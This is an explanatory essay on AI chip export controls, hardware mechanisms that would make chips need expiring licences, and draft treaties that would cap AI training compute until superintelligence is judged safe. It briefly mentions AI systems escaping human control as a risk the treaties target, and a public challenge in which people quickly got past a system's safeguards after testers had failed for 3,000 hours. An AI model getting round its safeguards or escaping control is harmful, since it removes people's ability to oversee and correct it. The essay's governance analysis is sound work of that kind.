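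State law already goes a little further. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish and explain any material change within 30 days. A developer can still lawfully weaken its promise if it publishes the new version and its reasons. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is small compared with the value of a leading model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance document to show how its practices fit this law and the European Union's rules.

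## AI chips with access that can be revoked or expire

OpenAI can withdraw access to Astra after releasing it, but a company that sells an AI chip normally cannot do the same once the chip is in the buyer's data centre. The United States attaches conditions to exports of advanced chips, and researchers have proposed chips that would stop working unless somebody kept renewing their permission to run.

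### The terms of American export licences

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the export licences. A licence covers only the goods, uses and parties in the application, and the exporter must tell recipients which conditions apply to them, according to BIS's *Issuance of licenses*. The regulation reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Protective administrative measures* allows BIS to revise, suspend or revoke any licence.

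In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. Under this "AI Diffusion Rule", 18 close allies could still buy freely, while many other countries could expect approval only up to a national cap, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Companies were due to comply from 15 May, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). BIS formally rescinded it in November 2026. The caps never limited anyone's purchases. The United States could drop them easily because it had imposed them alone and needed no other government's consent.

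Since 15 January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security has reviewed applications to export chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Previously, it refused them by default. The exporter must certify that American customers will not have to wait longer for their chips, that the buyer screens remote users, and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half the number shipped to American customers. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. Applications without the certifications still face a presumption of denial. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation newer than the H200, remain barred.

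American approval has not guaranteed delivery. The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but China restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 chips to encourage the use of Chinese chips, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips to China but did not explain why.

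In November 2025 the United States allowed G42, of the United Arab Emirates, and Humain, of Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met security and reporting requirements, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Saudi Arabia still depends on a licence of this kind, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can revoke. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* reports that the Emirates obtained better terms in July 2026, after fighting alongside the United States against Iran.

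G42 and an affiliate, Core42, can now buy advanced chips without a licence, but this permission "shall automatically expire on April 6, 2027" unless BIS gives notice otherwise, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). If the two have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep their status, and the secretary of commerce will decide after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) notes that the rule does not define an American company. It could mean one with its headquarters in the United States, an American parent or mostly American shareholders. The United States can therefore define the term shortly before the deadline, when G42 has most to lose. But the rule does not require G42 to return chips, so it would keep whatever it had bought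 by April and has a reason to buy heavily before then.

### Why a licence cannot bring chips back

Under its export regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can order chips in transit to be returned or unloaded at any port of call. After delivery, American officials cannot seize them without the host country's help. The United States can fine the exporter, bar the buyer from further purchases or prosecute people within its reach, but these penalties do not stop the chips from working. A nuclear supplier with a right of return faces the same difficulty, though chips are easier to hide than spent fuel because they are small and not radioactive.

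A chip buyer depends less on the next delivery than a reactor operator depends on fuel. Suppose that a chip is useful for five years and the United States stops supplying its owner after one. The owner loses access to newer chips, replacement parts and perhaps software updates, but still has four years of computing. The owner will eventually fall behind its competitors, which is a serious loss in a fast-moving industry, but the cut-off does not stop a training run already under way.

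On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule that tried to extend its control over chips beyond their delivery. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia. Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that will provide such companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers installed chips if their owner later starts renting them out in this way. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days of the rule taking effect.

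The main sanction for an existing data centre that does not comply is restricted access to future exports. BIS can make it unlawful to use an installed chip, but cannot switch the chip off. Its legal authority over remote access is also uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited this service since 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The threat still has some influence on companies that want more American chips. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China".

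### How a chip's licence could expire

Under a proposal called offline licensing, a chip would need a current licence to run at full speed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation.

The method relies on digital signatures. The licence issuer keeps a private key secret, and the manufacturer stores a matching public key in every chip. A chip can use the public key to check that the issuer signed a message, but nobody can use that key to forge a signature. To renew a licence, the chip's operator sends the issuer the chip's ID. The issuer signs a message containing the ID, a serial number and an allowance, such as 10²¹ operations. The operator then loads the message onto the chip.

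The chip checks the signature and identity number on each licence, so that a licence for one chip does not unlock another. It also checks that the serial number is new, so that the operator cannot reuse a licence. The chip then counts its operations and, when it has used up the allowance, stops or slows down until it receives another licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the method works without an internet connection, since the operator could carry licences into an isolated data centre on a memory stick.

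Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that a manufacturer could deliver by updating a chip's firmware, the low-level software that runs it. The chip would need three security features that he considers relatively common. Firmware verification makes the chip reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. Rollback protection stops the owner from reinstalling an earlier version that lacks the licence check. Secure memory that keeps its contents without power stops the owner from resetting the count by switching the chip off.

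A licence can expire after a set time or a set amount of computation. A time limit requires a clock that the owner cannot set back, which is harder to provide on an isolated chip. A computation limit needs no such clock, but the owner can leave the chip idle and save the allowance for later. An issuer worried about a sudden burst of activity might therefore want both limits. Neither shows what the chip computed, so a limit on AI training would need further verification.

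Under offline licensing, a chip stops working unless the issuer renews its licence, whereas an unmodified chip keeps running even after its export licence has been revoked. The issuer can restore a stopped chip with one new signed message, but the owner cannot recover the lost time, which may be expensive.

### Location checks and shared keys

A location check tests whether a chip is roughly where its owner says. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method that uses trusted "landmark" servers at known locations. If a chip is supposed to be in Malaysia, a server there sends it a signal, and the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity. The delay limits how far away the chip can be, because no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip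 can be at most 1,500 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer.

A location check can measure how long a chip takes to reply to a server. The owner can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a distant chip cannot pass as a nearby one unless someone has copied its secret key to a device close to the server. A slow network can make an honest owner look suspicious. The check alone does not stop a smuggled chip from working, but it could if the issuer renewed a chip's licence only after a successful check.

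States that do not trust one another might also share control of the licences. Cryptographers can split a signing key into parts and require a minimum number of them for a valid signature. If n states each hold a part and any k of them can sign, n − k + 1 refusals block a renewal. For example, if five states share the key and all five must sign, one refusal stops the chips. If any three can sign, three refusals are needed, but three states could also secretly license chips against the wishes of the other two.

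Requiring every state's consent gives each one a power like snapback under the Iran deal, but it also makes accidental shutdown more likely. Suppose each of the five states has a 5 per cent chance of failing to sign in a given month, through a political dispute or a technical fault, and that these failures are independent. The renewal then succeeds about 77 per cent of the time if all five must sign, and about 99.9 per cent of the time if any three are enough.

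### How much the licence period allows

The issuer can refuse the next licence, but the owner can use up the present one. The computation that remains possible after a renewal, C, is

C = N × r × u × T,

where N is the number of chips, r is the number of operations that each can perform per second, u is the share of that capacity in use, and T is the length of the licence in seconds. Take 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and run at 40 per cent of capacity. Thirty days contain about 2.6 million seconds, so the chips perform about 10²⁶ operations in one licence period. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act uses the same number as its threshold for a frontier model. If the issuer learns of a danger the day after renewing the licences, the owner can still train a model of about that size.

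| Licence period | Computation by 100,000 chips at 40 per cent use |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 year | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |

An owner that expected a refusal could run the chips harder. At 60 per cent of capacity, they would perform 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in the same 30 days. An allowance of 10²¹ operations per chip prevents this, because a chip running at full capacity would use it up in about 12 days.

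Short licences limit how much computation an owner can do after the issuer refuses a renewal, but they also make delays in renewal more serious for other owners. If customers rent the 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a missed renewal costs the owner $4.8 million a day. Owners would ask for a reserve of licences, much as India asked for a reserve of reactor fuel. But a three-month reserve would let an owner continue for three more months after a refusal.

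### What exists and what Congress may require

By December 2026, parts of such a system were on sale, but nobody had combined them into a general limit on what an AI chip could do.

| Part | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chips that can prove their identity | In products |
| Software that reports a chip's location | In products, including Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence |
| Location checks based on response time | Demonstrated on Nvidia H100s |
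| Expiring licences for all of an AI chip's computation | Proposal, with a published firmware design |
| Sealed enclosures that enforce rules on a chip | Proposal, with technical designs |
| Licences that need keys from several states | Proposal, based on established cryptography |

Chipmakers have experience with similar controls. They can activate some processor features remotely through firmware, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests adapting this method for AI chips. Nvidia's software for sharing a chip among virtual machines slows down without a valid licence, but an owner can avoid that limit by running the chip without the software. According to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, Nvidia announced at the end of November that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States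 to use Fleet Intelligence.

The main American bill on tracking chips is the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the committee's version did not require location tracking or remote shut-off, but Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* repeats a statement from the House committee on China that the bill would introduce location verification. By December the bill would have directed the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking the location or inventory of exported chips, according to Eastland.

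Congressional leaders have agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two related measures to the annual defence bill. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The other, the Match Act, would restrict chipmaking equipment. The last committee chairman whose consent they needed approved this on 3 December, but the package still had to pass. The Korea Times reported in November that the Trump administration had commented on the measures without endorsing them (*US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). As Eastland describes them, none of the three would make chips stop working when a licence expired.

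### Tampering and older chips

An owner who keeps a chip in its own building can attack it unobserved for months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* concedes that well-resourced actors might defeat firmware controls. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a stronger design, which seals the chip in an enclosure with a second processor that inspects the data going in and out. If sensors detect an attempt to open the enclosure, the system wipes the secret keys, and it could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses, though this would make false alarms expensive. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers adding hardware to existing designs, which would avoid waiting for a new generation of chips.

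How much tampering matters depends on whether an attack works on many chips at once. If an owner must spend $50,000 in a laboratory to unlock each chip, unlocking 100,000 costs $5 billion, and buying smuggled chips may be cheaper. But a single firmware flaw could let the owner unlock every chip running that firmware at almost no further cost. Giving each chip its own secret key protects against the laboratory attack but does little against a firmware flaw.

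Chips sold without any licence check are harder to control. Petrie estimated in 2024 that suitable existing chips could support offline licensing within a year, but their owners would have to install an update, and rollback protection works only after they do. A government could make the update a condition of buying new chips, which might persuade a cloud company in Malaysia but would not persuade a smuggler. Investigations have found large networks that resell Nvidia chips in China through shell companies. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* also describes research that found signs in Chinese models that they were trained on Blackwell chips, though this evidence is indirect.

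If the world's computing power doubles every year and all new chips have the licence check, older chips without it will provide only an eighth of the total after three years. But 100,000 of these older chips could still perform 10²⁶ operations a month until they wore out. Expiring licences could therefore soon affect which country leads in AI, but using them to enforce a fixed limit on dangerous training would take much longer.

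### Sabotage by the key-holder and other suppliers

A buyer also has to worry that the issuer might refuse renewal over a trade dispute or just before a war. The United States already uses its nuclear consent rights over South Korea to bargain about other matters. In July 2025, China's internet regulator raised a similar concern when it summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shut-off functions in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches.

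Expiry is less dangerous to the buyer than a remote kill switch. An issuer that can only withhold renewals cannot stop a chip before its licence runs out, so the buyer has some warning. Someone who stole the signing key could issue false licences but could not shut chips down early. An attack that disabled the issuer's office would eventually stop every chip, which is a reason to have several offices or shared keys. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* recommends open-source designs for the second processor, which would help buyers look for hidden functions. Buyers would still need to confirm that their chips matched the published design.

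Buyers who remain worried can look for another supplier. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that Chinese firms worked harder on their own chips after the 2022 American bans, and that Huawei made significant progress but remained behind Nvidia. India and South Africa similarly responded to nuclear cut-offs by making more of their own materials. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 suggest that it will accept weaker chips to gain independence, even when the American ones have no expiry date.

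The Gulf states have fewer alternatives for now. EnterpriseAM notes that no rival chip matches Blackwell for training, and that AMD's and Qualcomm's chips need the same American approvals. Suppose a buyer values a licensed American chip at 100 if it keeps working and at nothing if the issuer cuts it off at the start, and values an unrestricted rival chip at 60. The buyer should choose the American chip if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is below 40 per cent. If the rival chip's value rises to 90, that threshold falls to 10 per cent.

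## Proposed agreements to limit AI, and how they would end

Expiring licences could help governments enforce a limit on AI training, but governments would first have to agree on the limit and the conditions for lifting it. No such agreement exists. Two detailed proposals include similar limits on training compute, the amount of computation used to train a system, but very different ways of ending them.

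In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a fifteen-article treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be built without risking human extinction. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a similar limit and asks when governments should relax it. He uses the term "relaxation condition" for a condition that loosens the limits once it is met.

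| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Term | Unlimited | Five years, with a possible two more |
| Trigger for loosening the limits | None in the articles | Conditions that a new organisation proposes and the parties accept |
| Certifier | The United States and China, by consensus | The new organisation |
| Default rule | The limits continue | The agreement ends |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | Four months |
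| Duty on a state that leaves | Give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment | None stated |

### A ban with no end date

The MIRI draft prohibits training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, or training an existing model further with more than 10²³. Any training run above 10²² operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The 10²⁴ limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model in 2024, so companies could keep running their present models but could not train larger ones.

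An Executive Council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and oversee a technical body that coordinates inspections. The council would act only by consensus. In an emergency, the head of the technical body, acting alone, could change the training limits, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The articles do not say what would end the ban. Elsewhere in the paper, Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions, such as a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. They also want a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They leave the details open and expect the halt might last for decades. All parties could attend a review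 conference every three years, but only the council could vote to amend the agreement. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the limits in place by withholding its consent, much as the United States keeps Guantánamo Bay.

Scher and colleagues considered a shorter halt of five years, which they think might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They argue that leaders could end a long halt early if they came to think a shorter one acceptable, but under the proposed rules both council members would have to agree.

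A party may leave under the usual arms-control withdrawal clause. During the 12-month notice period, it must help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after leaving. It must also move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment to places under council-approved control or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, the remaining parties may still take "protective actions" if credible evidence suggests that it is trying to build superintelligence. These start with sanctions and can extend to cyberattacks and military strikes. A parallel version, *Article XV* of If Anyone Builds It, has almost the same terms but puts an international agency in charge of the certification, without the council members.

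### Five years to decide what would be safe

Finke assumes that China and NATO members sign the agreement, some weaker states do not, and no signatory can switch off another's chips. Apart from minor material pressures, only the fear of a damaged reputation would then make the great powers comply.

During the agreement's five years, the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the compute limit and later decide whether they had been met. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse, and catastrophic changes to society. If the parties accepted the conditions, the agreement would enter a new phase in which the limit could rise in steps. If they did not, they could agree to a two-year extension or let the agreement end.

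This default rule favours any government that wants to resume development, because it only has to reject every proposal. NATO has 32 members, so 33 governments would have to agree. If each independently had a 98 per cent chance of accepting a given set of conditions, all 33 would accept them only about half the time. Finke suggests that the parties could name a smaller group whose agreement would be enough.

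He derives the four months' notice from a scenario in which a state outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train at the permitted limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. If the notice period were longer, the members might still be bound by the limit when the outsider's data centre opened. With MIRI's 12 months' notice, they could remain bound for another eight months. Scher and colleagues would instead have the members stop the outsider, first by denying it chips and as a last resort by force. Their notice period gives the other members time to disarm the departing state.

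### How Finke rates the conditions

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. A condition is accurate if it reflects the true level of risk, even when companies work hard to satisfy its wording. It is verifiable if everybody can tell whether it has been met. It preserves sovereignty if a state whose view of AI changes has a plausible way out. It has precedent if it has been used successfully in earlier agreements. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, because he assumes that governments willing to negotiate would fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

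| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
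| Specifying the conditions later | Not applicable | Not applicable | High | Medium |

Finke calls the precedent for having no condition low in his text, but his table contradicts this. He also suggests that if an outsider came close to building more advanced AI, a party to such an agreement might be able to leave it by invoking a fundamental change of circumstances. But that ground covers only unforeseen changes, and negotiators who had read Finke would struggle to argue that they had not foreseen this one.

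Expert consensus falls under progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. The parties might appoint a council of experts and loosen the limits when it approved. Choosing what to ask the experts is difficult. Finke considers asking how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction, over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. As printed, his test is backwards because it would end the agreement if the risk were substantially *lower* with the agreement. Even if the test were worded correctly, governments might reject the answer because they were more cautious or less cautious than the experts, or cared more about unemployment. They would then see the council's power as a loss of sovereignty.

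The experts could instead judge whether a narrower condition had been met. They might require a mathematical proof that a useful class of AI systems cannot produce certain harmful outputs, a complete explanation of how a system arrives at its outputs, or a test in which paid testers fail to make a capable system produce anything harmful. Finke doesn't recommend any of these in particular and says none would be enough alone.

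Finke notes that a count of AI-related incidents would be easy to manipulate, because a state that wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose. It may also be unclear whether the AI system, its user or its maker caused the harm. More fundamentally, a safe record under the limits is weak evidence of what would happen without them. One database he cites counted 370 incidents in 2025, about one a day, and attributed 211 to malicious actors. A condition requiring no incidents might never be met, so the parties would have to agree on how many incidents, and how serious, would be acceptable. Given these problems, the rating of "high" for verifiability seems generous.

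Under the joint-project condition, governments would relax the agreement once they had created a single international AI project. Everyone could see whether the project existed, and its managers could spend more on safety without fearing that a competitor would overtake them. But the project would still need rules for deciding when to go ahead, which is the hard question. It might also become more powerful than any single member. If the condition required a particular country to take part, that country could keep the limits in force by staying out. Finke rates the precedent for this condition as low, but he doesn't discuss Intelsat, which is at least a partial precedent.

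Finke ranks his criteria but does not weight them. If the weights are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and high, medium and low ratings count as 3, 2 and 1, progress in preparedness scores 23 out of 30. The absence of incidents comes second with 21, and a fixed time limit scores 19. Progress in preparedness is also the only condition rated high for accuracy, the criterion Finke ranks first. Since nobody can yet define such progress well enough for a treaty, he proposes a time limit during which the new organisation would work out a definition.

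### Checking Finke's treaty history

Finke looked for precedents in arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Several of his details are wrong. He writes that Japan gave notice under the Washington Treaty at the end of a 24-year period, but Japan did so in December 1934, less than 13 years after signing. He gives the Non-Proliferation Treaty's notice period as six months, but Article X requires three. He also says the United States and Russia extended New START a month before it was due to expire, but they did so two days before.

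Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could build frontier AI, partly because the Washington Treaty was relatively successful without one. That treaty bound its members for almost 15 years, after which any member could end it for all of them. It is a precedent for a fixed period without early exit, which would fit his five-year term, but not for an agreement that nobody can leave.

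Finke's model for setting the conditions later is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose members promised research and cooperation but accepted no binding emissions cuts until the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke reverses the order, so that the parties accept limits first and work out afterwards how to relax them. This changes the bargaining, because the parties to an AI agreement would already be giving something up while they negotiated, whereas the countries negotiating over ozone could keep emitting until they reached agreement.

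The Broader Conclusion in the Iran deal, which Finke does not survey, is a closer precedent. Sanctions would have been lifted earlier if international inspectors had reached this finding.

### How inspectors would check a training limit

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how one government could check that another was keeping to a limit on training compute. Inspectors would first locate the chips, either by counting them on visits to data centres or by using chips that report their own location. They would then rule out data centres that could not support a large training run, and check what the others were being used for.

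The MIRI draft would make this easier by bringing the chips together. Within 120 days, each party would have to declare every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and house it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s could perform 10²² operations in about a week but would need about two years to perform 10²⁴. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory onwards, which is feasible because very few companies can make them.

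At a monitored data centre, the operator would keep a record of what each chip had done. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trusted and compare the results. The operator would then have to show that too little unexplained chip time remained for a prohibited run. If L is the limit and N × r × u × T is the total computation that the chips perform, as in the formula for licence periods, the share of chip time that inspectors can leave unexplained, f, must satisfy

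f < L / (N × r × u × T).

A data centre with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second and running at half capacity, carries out about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴ operations per run, inspectors would have to account for all but about 8 per cent of that chip time. If the operator spread a secret run over a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 0.6 per cent of the year's chip time.

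Restricting the connections between chips could help limit training, because chips usually have to exchange far more data during training than when a finished model answers questions in text. Inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of, say, 128 chips but only slow ones between groups. The chips could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Better methods of training across distant sites would weaken this safeguard and also make it easier to divide a prohibited run among many small data centres.

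Scher and Thiergart think verification is probably feasible, even soon, if governments will let inspectors in. Most of the technical methods need years of development, and Scher and Thiergart describe the check on large training runs as difficult. Computers that both the United States and China trust would be especially hard to provide. Interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers could fill some of the gaps.

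Under the MIRI draft, a short-notice inspection of a suspected site needs the consensus of the Executive Council. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection on its own territory, which Iran could not do under the 2015 deal. Scher and colleagues rely on both countries' intelligence services to make up for such limits.

### Why it is harder to verify that AI is safe enough

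Compliance with a training limit depends on what has already happened in a physical place, where chips take up space and draw power and inspectors can count them. To judge whether AI is safe enough to lift the limit, governments would have to predict how systems that nobody has built yet will behave, including when people try to misuse them.

Part of the problem is technical and may be solvable. A government that tests another country's model needs to confirm that it is testing the model in use, without learning the developer's secrets. Secure areas on a chip could run the test and prove which model was tested, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Even perfect security would not help much if the test were poor, and they describe the science of evaluating AI models as still in its early stages.

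Tests are better at revealing danger than at ruling it out. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300,000 failures a day for a system that handles a billion requests a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, and they probably do not when attackers are looking for requests the testers missed. Finke describes a system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without finding a method that worked on all ten test cases. When its developer opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days.

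The parties would also have to agree on how much risk is acceptable, which inspectors cannot measure. The IAEA has an agreed definition of the nuclear material it looks for, but governments have no comparable definition of safe AI. Companies that stood to gain from looser limits would train their systems to pass whatever test the parties chose. AI companies' own frameworks mostly cover when a model needs more safeguards, and Finke encourages the companies to develop them into statements of what would be sufficient to continue.

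### What a fixed compute cap allows

A limit on compute becomes looser over time because researchers find ways to train equally capable models with less of it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Effective compute expresses this progress as the amount of computation that the same result would have required with the original algorithms. If algorithms become a times as efficient each year, a fixed cap C allows effective compute after t years of

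E = C × aᵗ.

With a = 3 and t = 5, the factor is 3⁵ = 243, so a cap of 10²⁴ operations would allow the equivalent of 2.4 × 10²⁶. Finke's two extra years would raise the factor to 3⁷ = 2,187.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after five years | After seven years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7.6 times the cap | 17 times |
| 2 times | 32 times | 128 times |
| 3 times | 243 times | 2,187 times |

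Small training runs would also become more effective. The MIRI draft does not monitor runs below 10²² operations, but at the threefold rate, a run of about that size could match today's 10²⁴-operation runs in a little over four years. Keeping effective compute constant would mean lowering the main limit to about 4 × 10²¹ operations after five years, which 16 H100s could perform in about three days. Governments would then have to monitor quite small clusters, and eventually perhaps home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be morally undesirable even if it were possible.

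Progress might well be slower under a cap. Researchers usually test new methods by training models, and some methods can be shown to work only in large models, which the cap would rule out. Companies would also have less reason to pay for such work if they could not use the results in a much larger system. But they might move their researchers from building larger models to making small ones more efficient, and existing AI systems could help. The figure of 243 is an illustration, because the estimate behind it comes from years when developers were rapidly increasing their use of compute.

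Progress can also jump suddenly above its average rate. One study that Scher and colleagues cite found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress. They therefore want to prohibit or control research that would make general AI systems much more capable or much cheaper to train, without restricting applications such as medical diagnosis. Above 10²² operations, developers could use only methods on an approved list.

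Such a ban would be harder to check than a compute limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of. But they acknowledge that a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different approach to AI unnoticed. Finke's proposal has no research ban, so he expects AI to keep improving under the cap.

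### Objections and replies

Governments may refuse to accept a limit if they don't know what would lift it. Finke reports that some people see the lack of agreement on an exit as a barrier to any treaty. He suggests agreeing on the limit now and the exit later, when researchers will know more. States have often dealt with uncertainty this way, for example by renegotiating quotas under the coffee agreements. But coffee exporters that failed to agree risked only a few years of low prices, whereas failing to agree on an exit from AI limits could restart development that the parties considered too dangerous. Scher and colleagues avoid that risk by letting the limits continue, but governments would have to sign without knowing whether they would ever be released.

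An end date also gives companies and governments time to prepare for a race. Finke points out that developers who expected the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand. If a country had lawfully built data centres large enough for a run of 10²⁷ operations by the fifth year, its largest run could grow a thousandfold when a cap of 10²⁴ expired, on top of any gain from better algorithms. If the parties raised the limit tenfold each year instead, the same increase would take three years, and they could stop raising it if a new model behaved dangerously. But they can raise the limit gradually only if they accept relaxation conditions. Otherwise, Finke's default rule removes the whole limit at once.

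The MIRI draft lets the Executive Council restrict the yearly production of AI chips, so less computing capacity would be available when the limits ended. Finke says his agreement might need similar amendments, which would make it harder to enforce. Without them, a country that trusted the others less would have good reason to prepare for the end of the limits before the others did. If relaxing a limit proved to be a mistake, governments could lower it again, but they could not easily retrieve a model once copies had spread. They would then have to control how people use such models as well as how companies train them.

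Critics of a long halt worry that the supervising body would never give up its power. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would oversee the world's large AI data centres, keep track of researchers and decide when to end these controls. Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarian governments could abuse such powers, but argue that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence under present conditions, they say, between one and ten people might control it. They also suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. The draft limits the head of the technical body to two four-year terms. These measures restrain the technical body more than they restrain the two governments, which together make the final decisions. An end date like Finke's would remove the governments' power to decide when the controls end, but would apply whether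 or not AI had become safe.

Enforcement is weakest against a powerful state that leaves. The MIRI draft requires such a state to surrender its chips just when it has decided that it needs them. Nuclear suppliers with a right to take back what they supplied face the same difficulty. Scher and colleagues themselves cite North Korea, which kept its nuclear programme despite sanctions. A threat of air strikes might deter a small country, but it would be much less believable against the United States or China because it would risk nuclear war.

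Scher and colleagues answer that governments could add stronger measures, though their draft leaves these out. The United States and China might install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chip clusters, use chips that several states must keep licensing, or place important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Finke would also welcome such technology but assumes the parties don't have it, so he tries to make withdrawal orderly, since a state with no lawful way out might break the agreement.

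### What governments and companies have supported

Support for a halt has come mainly from outside government. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The ban would last until there was strong public support and, as Scher and colleagues quote the statement, "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The quoted wording amounts to a condition for lifting the ban, but doesn't name anyone to decide when scientists have reached a consensus.

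According to Finke, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured slower development at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed pacing development to gain "an extra year or two". That is much shorter than Finke's five years or the decades that Scher and colleagues think may be necessary. Such a short delay would demand less of governments and companies, but would help only if they could use the time well.

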